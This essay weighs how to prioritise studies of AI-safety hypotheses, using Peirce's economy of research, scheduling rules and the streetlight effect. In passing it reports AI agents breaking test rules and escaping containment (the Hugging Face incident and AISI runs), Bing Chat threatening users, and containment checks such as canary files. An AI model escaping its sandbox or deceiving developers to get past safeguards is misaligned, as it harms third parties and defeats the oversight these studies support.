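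On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms, and asked for "NTSB-level access", the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants future inquiries to cover whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. In the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI has studied those questions, so nobody outside the company has checked the work meant to prevent another accident.

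### Reporting duties and their effect

Some governments already require AI developers to report safety incidents. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

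These duties differ from the aviation model in two ways. First, under the Californian law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards may also qualify. The law would probably not have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System exists to collect the aviation equivalent of such events. Second, none of the three laws creates a counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, so even if they worked perfectly, they would test only part of the reporting hypothesis.

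No data yet show whether reporting has made AI accidents rarer or more common. The laws are too new, and the sudden run of disclosures in the summer of 2026 may mean that accidents increased or that companies began looking for them. To tell which happened, we need to know how many tests companies ran and how many went wrong.

If testers published both numbers, they could learn about near misses fairly quickly. Suppose AISI repeated its 122 runs with the new controls and no agent broke the rules. If the underlying rate were still 8% and the runs were independent, the chance of this result would be about 3 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the runs are kept separate, unlike those in July. The result would show that AISI's controls prevent near misses, but AISI would still have to find out whether other organisations adopt the controls after reading its report and whether severe accidents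 also become rarer.

### Whether a correct prediction vindicates the analogy

The analogy with laboratory accidents suggested that AI tests would sometimes cause harm outside the test, and some tests have. That does not by itself justify more trust in analogies with biosafety, or in historical analogies generally.

How much a successful prediction should raise our confidence in historical analogy depends on how surprising the prediction was. Suppose we initially think the method is equally likely to be reliable or useless. If a reliable method would have predicted the 2026 incidents with probability 0.9 and a useless one with probability 0.85, the success raises our confidence that the method is reliable only from 0.50 to 0.51. We invented these numbers, but the second probability should be high, because people who had never heard of the Birmingham smallpox case could have made the same prediction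 after seeing a software test send emails to real customers.

We also need to count the predictions that fail. Suppose somebody wrote down 20 predictions based on historical analogies, and a reliable method gets 70% of such predictions right while a useless one gets 50%. If we started with a 0.50 probability that the method is reliable, 14 correct predictions would raise it to 0.84, and 10 would lower it to 0.15.

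The list of predictions has to be written before the events, with a clear rule for what counts as success. The word "sometimes" makes the containment hypothesis very easy to satisfy, and "far enough ahead" in the secrecy hypothesis could mean almost anything until someone specifies how many months the safety work needs. A fair list would also include ideas that haven't worked out so far, such as Barak's suggestion that AI would learn better from examples arranged like a school curriculum. It would also need a second set of predictions, made by people who know AI well but don't use history, to show whether the analogies add anything.

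Nobody appears to have scored historical analogies about AI in this way. If we started with the three hypotheses here, we would have one easy success and two that we can't score yet.

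## The case for testing the easiest hypotheses first

One well-documented accident was enough to confirm the containment hypothesis, but a fair test of the reporting hypothesis could take years. Anyone who can pay for only one study at a time has to choose which hypothesis to test first. The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce thought the cost of testing a hypothesis should usually count for more than how likely it seems.

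### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce first treated research as an economic problem in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879). A scientist has limited money, time and energy, and wants to use them to make the most valuable addition to knowledge. Peirce defined a problem's economic urgency as how much more useful a slightly more accurate answer would be, divided by the extra resources needed to get it. The scientist should work on the most urgent problem until it is only as urgent as the next one. She should then divide her effort to keep the two equally urgent, and take up a third when their urgency falls to its level.

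Research on a topic becomes less urgent as it progresses because the first results are usually valuable and take few resources, while later ones take more and matter less. Peirce gave the example of early chemistry, when Wollaston made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray. By Peirce's time, a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment couldn't find anything as interesting.

For measurements, he gave a formula:

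urgency = (*h* / *k*) × *r*⁴ / √(*a* + *r*²)

Here *r* is the likely error in what we know so far, *h* reflects the value of a better answer, *k* reflects the cost of each observation, and *a* is a constant that allows for other sources of uncertainty. Halving the cost of each observation doubles the urgency, while doubling the error multiplies it by between eight and sixteen, depending on *a*. Peirce concluded that our ignorance of a question matters three to four times as much as either the value of the answer or the cost of finding it.

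In the 1879 note, Peirce favours questions that nobody has looked at yet, because a little work on them can teach us a lot. He doesn't favour questions just because they are easy. He later gave similar advice about research funding, saying that scientists should keep using the equipment and training they already had, but that most new money should go to new fields.

Peirce's note went almost unnoticed for about a century, until the philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote about it in the 1970s, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013). In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (1994), Wible thinks one could even call it the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

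By 1901 Peirce was more concerned with the number of competing hypotheses. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, he observed that several able people may spend their whole working lives disproving a single hypothesis, while the number of possible hypotheses may be very great, and in physics sometimes infinite. In another paper that year, on the logic of drawing history from ancient documents, he recommended giving precedence to a hypothesis that is very easy to test, even if it is otherwise barely admissible, because refuting it leaves fewer to consider. The scholars who deciphered cuneiform, he wrote, began with one or two hypotheses that nobody considered likely, and gained a great deal by quickly refuting them.

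Peirce stated the rule most plainly in a 1903 lecture. If we can test one hypothesis in two or three days and another might take a month, we should test the quicker one first, even if it seems much less likely.

### Three days or thirty

Suppose a single team has to run two tests one after the other, a quick one that takes 3 days and a slow one that takes 30. Both orders take 33 days in total. If the team runs the quick test first, it gets answers on days 3 and 33, an average wait of 18 days. If it runs the slow test first, it gets them on days 30 and 33, an average wait of 31.5 days.

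The average treats the two answers as equally urgent. To compare the orders when one answer is more urgent, we can assign a harm to each day of waiting for each answer. Doing the quick test first delays the slow answer by 3 days, and doing the slow test first delays the quick answer by 30. The slow test should therefore go first only if delaying its answer by a day does more than ten times as much harm as delaying the quick answer by a day. In this table, each day of waiting for the quick answer does 1 unit of harm.

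| Cost of each day of waiting for the slow answer | Total cost, quick test first | Total cost, slow test first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 63 |
| 5 | 168 | 183 |
| 10 | 333 | 333 |
| 20 | 663 | 633 |

This is a case of Smith's rule, which *Unrelated Machine Scheduling of Jobs with Uniform Smith Ratios* (2016) traces to a result of 1956. The rule minimises the total loss from waiting when jobs have to be done one at a time. One divides each job's loss per day of delay by the number of days it takes, and starts with the job that has the highest ratio.

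The rule supports Peirce's remark that a less likely hypothesis can deserve to go first, but a large enough difference in likelihood or stakes outweighs a tenfold difference in time. Suppose that an answer is useful only if the hypothesis is true, and that two true hypotheses would be equally useful. If the quick hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true and the slow one 40%, the slow answer is worth eight times as much on average but takes ten times as long, so the quick test still goes first. If the slow hypothesis has a 60% chance, its answer is worth twelve times as much, so the slow test goes first.

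The calculation assumes that each answer is useful on its own. For the secrecy hypothesis, we need to know both how long a leading AI developer stays ahead and how long its safety work takes. If neither figure is useful without the other, the order in which we study them makes no difference, because we have to wait until day 33 to have both.

Peirce's advice is only about the order of the tests. He compared choosing a hypothesis to entering it on a "docket of cases to be tried", and a court that hears short cases first still has to hear the long ones. Neither his argument nor Smith's rule implies that we should drop a hypothesis because it is slow to test, and in our example the slow test still starts on day 4.

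### Testing part of a slow hypothesis

A hypothesis that takes a long time to test often includes a claim that we can test quickly. Peirce advised splitting a hypothesis into its smallest parts and testing them one at a time, and used the game of twenty questions to show why. If each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, twenty questions are enough to pick out one object among 1,048,576 (2²⁰). He estimated that we could find with twenty skilful hypotheses what we might miss with two hundred thousand stupid ones.

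The reporting hypothesis, for instance, can be true only if investigators can find causes of AI failures that companies are able to remove. Suppose that a full study of the hypothesis would take 30 months, that we could check this one condition in 3, and that the check has a 20% chance of showing that investigators almost never find such causes. If we do the check first, we expect to spend 3 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 months, instead of the 30 we would spend by starting the full study at once. The check saves time whenever its chance of ending the inquiry is above 10%. (We invented these numbers.)

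For the same reason, Peirce recommended starting with the prediction that seems least likely to come true. One failed prediction can refute even a valuable hypothesis, but one success can hardly ever establish it. He also favored any hypothesis that we would largely test anyway while testing another. A developer that searches the records of all its AI tests for escapes would have the evidence it needs on the containment hypothesis. It would also have a list of near misses, which a study of the reporting hypothesis needs as its starting point.

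### Why the argument suits hypotheses from analogies

Peirce complained in 1903 that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes a great deal of time, energy and money. This is especially true of hypotheses that come from historical analogies. Anyone who has read about the Soviet atomic spies can think of several claims about AI in an afternoon, and can produce a long list with an AI system's help.

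The order matters more as the list grows. Suppose history has given us twenty hypotheses, ten of which take 3 days each to test and ten of which take 30. The whole list takes 330 days in any order. If we start with the quick ones, we have ten answers after 30 days. If we start with the slow ones, we have one answer by then and don't get the first of the quick ones until day 303.

Ordering such a list by probability is also hard. Peirce called likelihoods "treacherous guides" because most just express our preconceived ideas, and he thought nothing had wasted more research effort than attachment to them. He made an exception for strong, objective evidence. If a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would answer, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." But even then, he said, the improbability matters only because it makes the test a bad use of time.

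Peirce trusted people's guesses about simple mechanics and about how other people think and feel, because experience had shown that these guesses are often right. The secrecy and reporting hypotheses are partly about how employees, rivals and managers behave, so our hunches about them may be somewhat reliable. We have much less reason to trust our hunches about what an AI system will do during a test.

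Historical counts can make the probabilities more objective, but not very precise. Two counts of past technologies put the share with a big, sudden jump at about 8% and 32%. Suppose the probabilities of two hypotheses might differ by a factor of four in either direction. If the hypotheses would be equally useful when true, and one takes ten times as long to test, Smith's rule puts the quick one first across that whole range. We can often estimate the length of a test to better than a factor of four, at least if we have run similar tests before.

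Another reason to test quickly is that people can start to assume an untested hypothesis is true. For example, one paper about AI incidents has already repeated another's claim that shared accident records made flying much safer, without adding new evidence. Even a quick, rough test gives later writers a result to cite instead. This matters most for claims that sound sensible, because few people will ask whether anyone has tested them.

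### A catastrophe that physicists could rule out on paper

The most frightening hypotheses aren't always the slowest to test, even though nobody can safely try them out, as an episode from the Manhattan Project shows. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that some of the project's scientists worried that the heat of an atomic bomb could start a chain reaction in the air, ignite the whole atmosphere and end all life on Earth. They couldn't test this by exploding a bomb, because if the worry was correct, nobody would survive to record the result.

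The scientists could calculate the answer instead, because the hypothesis was about a specific physical process that they understood well enough. The fire could spread only if nuclear reactions in the air released energy faster than the hot region lost it. The calculation indicated that ignition was very unlikely, and they went ahead with the first test explosion in July 1945.

Smith's rule ranks this hypothesis first, even though hardly anybody thought it probable. A few people could do the calculation without building anything, and the answer was enormously valuable, but only if it came before the explosion.

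Participants disagreed about how certain the answer was. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop if the chance of ignition was above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in 1976 that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". A calculated risk of three in a million means little unless the chance of a mistake in the calculation is also tiny. Able physicists made mistakes during the same war, including wrong measurements of graphite in Britain and Germany.

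In 1999 physicists used existing observations to address a similar worry, that a new particle collider on Long Island might destroy the planet. Cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions on the moon without destroying it. From this the physicists calculated an upper limit on the risk, but the limit ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on their assumptions.

Biologists in the 1970s had no theory for predicting whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, and Paul Berg later said that they had no data either. AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the chance that an advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. But they can answer some narrower questions with little effort before a test, such as whether the computer they plan to use has any connection to the internet. How quickly we can test a frightening hypothesis therefore depends on how precisely someone has stated it and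 how much we already know about the process it describes.

### Estimating costs and gains in advance

The obvious objection is that we can't know in advance how much work a study will take or what we will learn from it. Smith's rule requires knowing how long each study will take and how much we would lose by delaying it, and for many hypotheses we would have to guess both.

Duerr and Fischer develop Peirce's idea into a general account of which scientific ideas deserve work. They accept that we can't directly measure how much we would gain by pursuing an idea or what resources it would take, so they propose judging by features we can already see. An idea that seems likely to explain a lot, or to connect facts that had seemed unrelated, suggests a large gain. Simplicity and familiar methods suggest that the work will take few resources. People who know the field then weigh these signs against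 each other. They don't need a common unit, but they have to be consistent, so that the weights they use now would also give sensible results in other cases.

If two projects need the same effort, we should choose the one with the larger expected gain, and if the expected gains are equal, the one that needs less effort. Usually projects differ in both effort and expected gain, and then competent people may reasonably disagree about which to choose.

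Duerr and Fischer think this is more reliable than Laudan's test, which measures how fast an idea has been solving problems. Work on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived. It would not have been worth pursuing in those years by Laudan's test, but progress may have been slow because few physicists were working on it. Similarly, if we have learned little about whether incident reporting makes AI safer, the reason may be that few people have tried to find out.

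Fischer has since applied the same approach to experiments. An experiment is likely to bring a large gain if it picks up the effect we care about and little else, gives precise results, depends on few doubtful assumptions, and can detect many different things. It is likely to be cheap if its design is simple and it continues earlier work, so researchers can reuse their skills and equipment. Fischer cites one account in which a planned particle collider in Texas failed partly because the site had poor infrastructure and no existing accelerators.

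These signs can help us choose between two ways of studying the containment hypothesis. Leaving a harmless file just outside the test environment is simple, fits into tests that developers already run, and gives a clear result, because only a system that had escaped should touch the file. But this test would miss a system that got out by another route. Reading the full records of every agent's actions would catch more kinds of escape, but there can be too much to read, as METR's investigators found after the attack on Hugging Face. It seems sensible to start with the file and read the full records of a sample of runs.

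For durations, the objection also has a mathematical answer. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) proves a limit on how much bad estimates can increase the total loss from waiting. If we order jobs by Smith's rule and each job may take anywhere from half to twice as long as we estimated, our comparison of two jobs can be wrong by a factor of up to 2 × 2 = 4. The total loss will be at most √4 = 2 times what it would be if we knew the true durations. If the estimates could be three times too high or too low, the limit is three times the smallest possible loss. No fixed rule can guarantee a lower limit from the same estimates.

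This result applies to a single team that finishes each job before starting the next. With several teams working in parallel, the rule's schedule can be up to about 21% worse than the best one even when we know every duration exactly, which is a small loss for such a simple method.

But the proof assumes we know how much we lose by waiting, which is usually the harder thing to estimate. Fischer's signs don't help much with this either when experiments address different questions. He warns that being simpler and cheaper doesn't show that a small device for trapping single particles deserves work more than a giant collider, since the two do different things. Likewise, even if we knew that testing the containment hypothesis would take three weeks and testing the reporting hypothesis three years, we would still have to judge how much we would lose with each month that we lacked an answer.

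## The case against letting feasibility decide

Peirce advised running quick tests before slow ones, on the assumption that the slow ones would be run eventually. That assumption holds for a fixed list, but people keep thinking of new hypotheses. Suppose a team has one 30-day test waiting, and somebody proposes a new 3-day test every three days. If the team always runs the shortest test next, it never starts the long one. It could set aside some time for slow tests, but then it would need a criterion other than feasibility to choose among them.

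### The streetlight effect

Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, describes the streetlight effect as a bias in which we look for things only where searching is easiest. In an old joke that illustrates it, a drunk man searches for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, even though he dropped it somewhere else.

Genetics provides good evidence that this happens in science. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and most research is on a small minority of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used each gene's physical, chemical and biological properties to predict how many papers scientists had published on it. With 430 properties, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Just 15 properties did almost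 as well, including the length of the gene and how much of its product various tissues contain. Scientists already suspected that all 15 affected how easily they could study a gene by traditional methods.

Some of this concentration is sensible. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely to show certain signs of medical or biological importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least studied ones. The same kind of model predicted government funding better from a gene's basic properties (a correlation of 0.70) than from its known links to disease alone (0.43).

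Past attention also makes a gene easier to study. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* describes how an experiment may produce hundreds of interesting genes, which researchers look up in a database. They follow up the genes that already have entries, add what they learn, and ignore the rest. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

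Even accurate data can narrow a search. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, ran a game in which players chose among five mountains that hid gems of different values. Each player chose twice, and after the first round everyone saw what the chosen mountains contained. Players who picked the same mountain each received its full value. When the experimenters revealed a mountain of middling value at the start, groups became 56% less likely to find the best one and earned 5% less.

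Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there are five players and the known mountain is worth 50. An unknown one has a 20% chance of being worth 100, a 20% chance of being worth 50 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, so it is worth 30 on average. Whoever tries it in the first round expects to lose 20 compared with choosing the known mountain. In the second round, the chance of having found a better mountain is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 to each player. The group expects to gain 50 for a loss of 20, but nobody explores because the explorer bears the whole loss and gets back only 10.

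Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on thousands of diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early candidates had looked poor. The delay averaged 2.8 years. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, but the experiment and the medical data agree.

AI safety research may have this problem too. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 94% relied on automated metrics. Such metrics are of little use for studying the reporting hypothesis, which concerns what companies do after something goes wrong. Ease of measurement may not be the main reason for their use, though. Most of the papers came from machine learning conferences, where such metrics are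 normal, and Silva blames the field's narrow scope on its history and values.

*Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies and academics work more on threats they can easily identify. Someone can recognise a harmful image at a glance, but may have to follow many conversations to see that a chatbot is harming its user. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead blames commercial incentives for the neglect of harms from AI systems already in use. If that is right, cheaper research methods alone won't end the neglect.

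Choosing questions because they are neglected would probably work no better than choosing them because they are easy to study. Stoeger and colleagues acknowledge that simply studying little-known genes might not be very informative and could put junior scientists' careers at risk. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that neglected genes tend to be less active, and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study with standard methods. The streetlight effect is a good reason to check what we are leaving out, but it doesn't show that we can answer the neglected questions.

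### Severe outcomes at low probability

The most frightening hypotheses about AI are often hard to test, so a rule that favours easily tested hypotheses will tend to postpone them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make seals in the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

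Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that the standard of proof should depend on which mistake is worse. Hospitals treat many people for suspected heart attacks they turn out not to have, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price argues that if AI could kill everyone, the heavier burden of proof falls on people who want to set the risk aside.

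He suggests 1 in 10 million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, even that risk amounts to 800 expected deaths.

This bar is so low that a great many hypotheses can clear it. If fifty do, the principle implies that we should take all fifty seriously, but it gives us no way to choose which to study first. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that people working on the immediate and long-term risks of AI collaborate.

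Taking a hypothesis seriously might mean spending a day working out whether it can be usefully studied. If it can't, no study of it is worthwhile, however severe the outcome would be. But a small chance of success may be enough to justify a study. Ranking by feasibility alone would put a study with a 90% chance of an answer worth 50 units above one with a 1% chance of an answer worth 10,000, even though the first has an expected value of 45 and the second 100.

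### When the easy measurement misleads

Doctors once routinely gave heart-attack patients drugs that steadied an irregular heartbeat. According to Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, cardiologists realised in the early 1990s that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year. Doctors had focused on the heartbeat, which they could measure immediately, and overlooked deaths, which took longer to show up.

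*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes similar problems in AI. Developers can easily spot openly hostile statements about a group and train a model not to make them. The model may still show bias in the words and ideas it associates with that group, which is much harder to measure. The paper also cites a study of harmlessness tests, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general ability.

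A better test of the reporting hypothesis than the tempting count of incident reports would be how often a failure recurs after investigators have identified its cause, since preventing a recurrence is part of the supposed mechanism. A new law could increase the number of reports tenfold without preventing any accidents.

Even this could mislead. The drugs were supposed to save lives partly by steadying the heartbeat, but they did harm that didn't show in the heartbeat. Likewise, a reporting law might get known faults repaired while discouraging companies from looking for new ones.

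But we can't insist on measuring only the final outcome, because severe AI accidents are rare and we want to learn how to prevent them before many have happened. Researchers can instead use several indirect measurements that would fail for different reasons. In this case, they could count recurring failures and have outsiders search for faults that companies have missed.

### Making a question easier to answer

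How hard a question is to study depends partly on what people have recorded and who is allowed to see it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them. Outsiders asking whether investigators could have found a removable cause would have had little evidence to work with, though Microsoft probably had much of what they needed.

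Casper and colleagues argue that postponing transparency rules until the evidence for them is complete is counterproductive, because the rules would help produce that evidence. They propose 15 regulatory goals that would make AI risks easier to identify and study, and find room for improvement in the European Union and all six countries they examine. Some of the AI incident reporting duties described earlier have since come into force.

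A duty to log every test run would help most with the containment hypothesis, and access to companies' internal records would help most with the secrecy hypothesis.

These rules also have drawbacks. A company that has to hand over its records may write less down, and some secrets would be dangerous to share even with researchers. Partial disclosure could also recreate the streetlight effect. If companies published details only of successful break-ins, researchers might concentrate on those cases and neglect other failures. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights" that illuminate a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project, which mapped all our genes. For AI tests, this suggests collecting basic facts about every run before detailed records of a few.

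### Comparing four rules on the same studies

Suppose we are considering one study for each of our three hypotheses. In the reporting study, independent investigators would look for removable causes in a sample of past AI failures, which is quicker than waiting to see whether accidents become rarer. AI tests have already caused harm outside the test, so the containment study would estimate how often this happens. The secrecy study would estimate how long secrecy keeps a developer ahead and how long its safety work takes.

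The numbers below are invented, and values and costs are in the same units. The calculation is simpler than Nyrup's equation because it assigns the same value to a reliable answer whether the hypothesis turns out true or false.

| Study | Value of a reliable answer | Chance of getting one | Cost | Expected value | Expected value minus cost | Expected value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
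| Reporting | 20 | 0.7 | 3 | 14 | 11 | 4.7 |
| Containment | 40 | 0.5 | 6 | 20 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Secrecy | 100 | 0.15 | 8 | 15 | 7 | 1.9 |

If we put feasibility first, we choose the reporting study, which is the cheapest and the most likely to succeed. If we put importance first, we choose the secrecy study. If we subtract the cost from the expected value, we choose the containment study, but if we divide the expected value by the cost, we choose the reporting study again.

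Ranking studies by feasibility alone ignores what their answers are worth, just as ranking them by importance alone ignores the chance of getting an answer. Suppose we add a study that costs 2 units and has a 0.9 chance of producing an answer worth 1 unit. It would rank first on feasibility, but we would expect to lose 1.1 units by funding it.

If money is no obstacle, we should fund all three studies, since each is worth more than it costs. If we can run only one, perhaps because we have only one team, and can spend any leftover money well elsewhere, we should choose the study with the largest expected value minus cost.

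Expected value per unit of cost is the right measure when we have a fixed budget and many studies to spend it on. With 24 units, we could fund eight studies like the reporting one, with a total expected value of 112. The same money would fund four like the containment study, with a total of 80, or three like the secrecy study, with a total of 45. The figure of 112 assumes we can find eight different questions as good as the reporting one, since answering the same question eight times would be worth little more than answering it once.

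The rule can fail when there are few studies to choose from. With a budget of 6 and only the three studies in the table, it selects the reporting study, worth 14, and the remaining 3 units aren't enough for either of the others. The containment study would use the whole budget and is worth 20.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a reliable answer. If the investigators in the reporting study tended to settle for superficial causes, the chance of a reliable answer might be 0.3 instead of 0.7. The study would then be worth 3 after costs, or 2.0 per unit of cost, and the containment study would rank above it on both measures.

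We can use the same table to decide how much to pay for better access. Suppose seeing companies' internal records would raise the secrecy study's chance of success from 0.15 to 0.3. Its expected value minus cost would rise from 7 to 22, so access would be worth up to 15 units to someone already committed to that study. Someone who could run only one study should pay no more than 8, because above that price the containment study, worth 14 after costs, is the better choice. Access that helped with several studies could be worth more.

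### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

People usually rank research problems with rough scores. In a 2022 post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author gave twelve research areas between one and three dots each for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on the problem) and tractability (how easy it is to make progress). The table below shows four of the twelve. The post gives no overall score, so the last column is the product of the three dot counts.

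| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to defend computer systems | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Making AI honest | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Making AI systems cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Understanding how models work inside | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Ranking by tractability alone puts computer defence first, although it is the only one of the four without the top score for importance. Multiplying the scores ties it with honesty. We shouldn't take the product too literally, because three dots don't necessarily mean three times as much as one.

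Nine of the twelve areas get three dots for importance and none gets one, so the areas differ mainly in their other two scores. This may be reasonable for a list of problems the authors had already selected as important. But a scale that gives most entries the same score can't show whether one is a hundred times as important as another.

Our table of studies leaves out neglectedness, which accounts for the chance that somebody else will find the answer anyway. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another group will soon settle the reporting question. Our study would make a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases, so its expected value would fall from 14 to 2.8, slightly less than its cost. Neglectedness scores also go out of date. Hendrycks and his co-author expected honesty to become less neglected soon because it was easy to interest other researchers in the idea.

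Feasibility had also affected the list before they gave out any dots, because they included only problems open to experimental machine learning research. They said that the list didn't cover all of AI safety. The secrecy and reporting hypotheses are mostly about how people and companies behave, so neither would have qualified, however important it was. Any ranking like this needs a check of what its entry rules excluded.

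### Several possible futures

An answer that is valuable now may be worthless in ten years. Virmajoki (2023) argues in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* that research is worth pursuing only in relation to a goal or a possible future. He therefore wants to judge criteria for choosing research by how well they prepare us for several futures of science. His blog post *What Should We Do in Science?* lists seven criteria from the literature, only one of which is a version of Peirce's advice.

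His example is the debate over the Future Circular Collider, a proposed particle collider. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks it would cost too much given the chances of a discovery. The philosopher Michela Massimi replies that ruling out possibilities is also progress, and that even failed searches could help lead to a new theory. Which of them is right depends partly on whether today's physics will last or face a crisis. A criterion that rewards only extensions of successful research prepares us for the case where today's physics lasts, but leaves us without alternatives if a crisis comes.

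Some philosophers, following Paul Feyerabend, object that we can tell only in retrospect which research was worth pursuing, because research can overturn the standards we used to choose it. Virmajoki replies that we don't have to predict a study's result to judge whether it will be informative. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but we can estimate whether an experiment is good enough for us to find out.

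We can apply his approach to the three studies by changing the values in our table. If a leading AI developer plans to leave its safety work to the end, an answer about secrecy may well be worth 100. If all the leading developers do their safety work as they go along, the same answer might be worth 10, and the secrecy study would lose 6.5 units on average. The containment study is a safer choice because developers will probably need to test dangerous abilities in either case. A study that is easy today only because one company shares its data may also become impossible once that company stops.

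Virmajoki deliberately doesn't say how to judge which futures are likely. He thinks an unlikely future can still be significant enough to prepare for. That is sensible, but funding applicants can imagine a future in which almost any study would be useful. To divide a budget, we need at least a rough idea of how probable each future is.

### Acting without an answer

Whether to study a hypothesis and whether to act on it are separate decisions. Suppose that isolating a test computer costs 1 unit and would prevent 500 units of harm if an AI system tried to escape. Isolation is worth the cost if the chance of an attempt is above 1 in 500. If a study could reliably settle by tomorrow whether the system will try, and cost a tenth of a unit, we might wait a day. If no study can settle it, we have to act on the probability we have, and isolation may be justified even though a study would waste money.

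Opponents of early regulation often ask for more evidence first. Casper and colleagues quote California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill and asked for practices "rooted in science and fact". They also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that we can't meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI because we have no past data to calibrate predictions. Bommasani and colleagues want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

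That last demand is reasonable for a policy that would be expensive and hard to reverse, but much less so for keeping records or disconnecting a test computer, measures that cost little and that we can end if they prove unnecessary. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen people who wrote Bommasani and colleagues' article had industry affiliations that it didn't list. These are reasons to check the article's claims carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

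The lack of a test also does not make a frightening hypothesis more probable. A hypothesis gains support from going unrefuted only if somebody has run a test that could have refuted it. If no such test is possible, the hypothesis will go unrefuted whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability does not change.

Price's low bar must also apply to the dangers of a precaution. If someone wants to delay an AI system because it might cause a catastrophe, an opponent may reply that the delay could let a more reckless developer build one first. If neither side can test its claim and both outcomes would be equally bad, they have to compare how likely each outcome is, using what they know about the mechanisms involved. The comparison is easy for an isolated test computer, because it is hard to think of any way that disconnecting it could cause a catastrophe.
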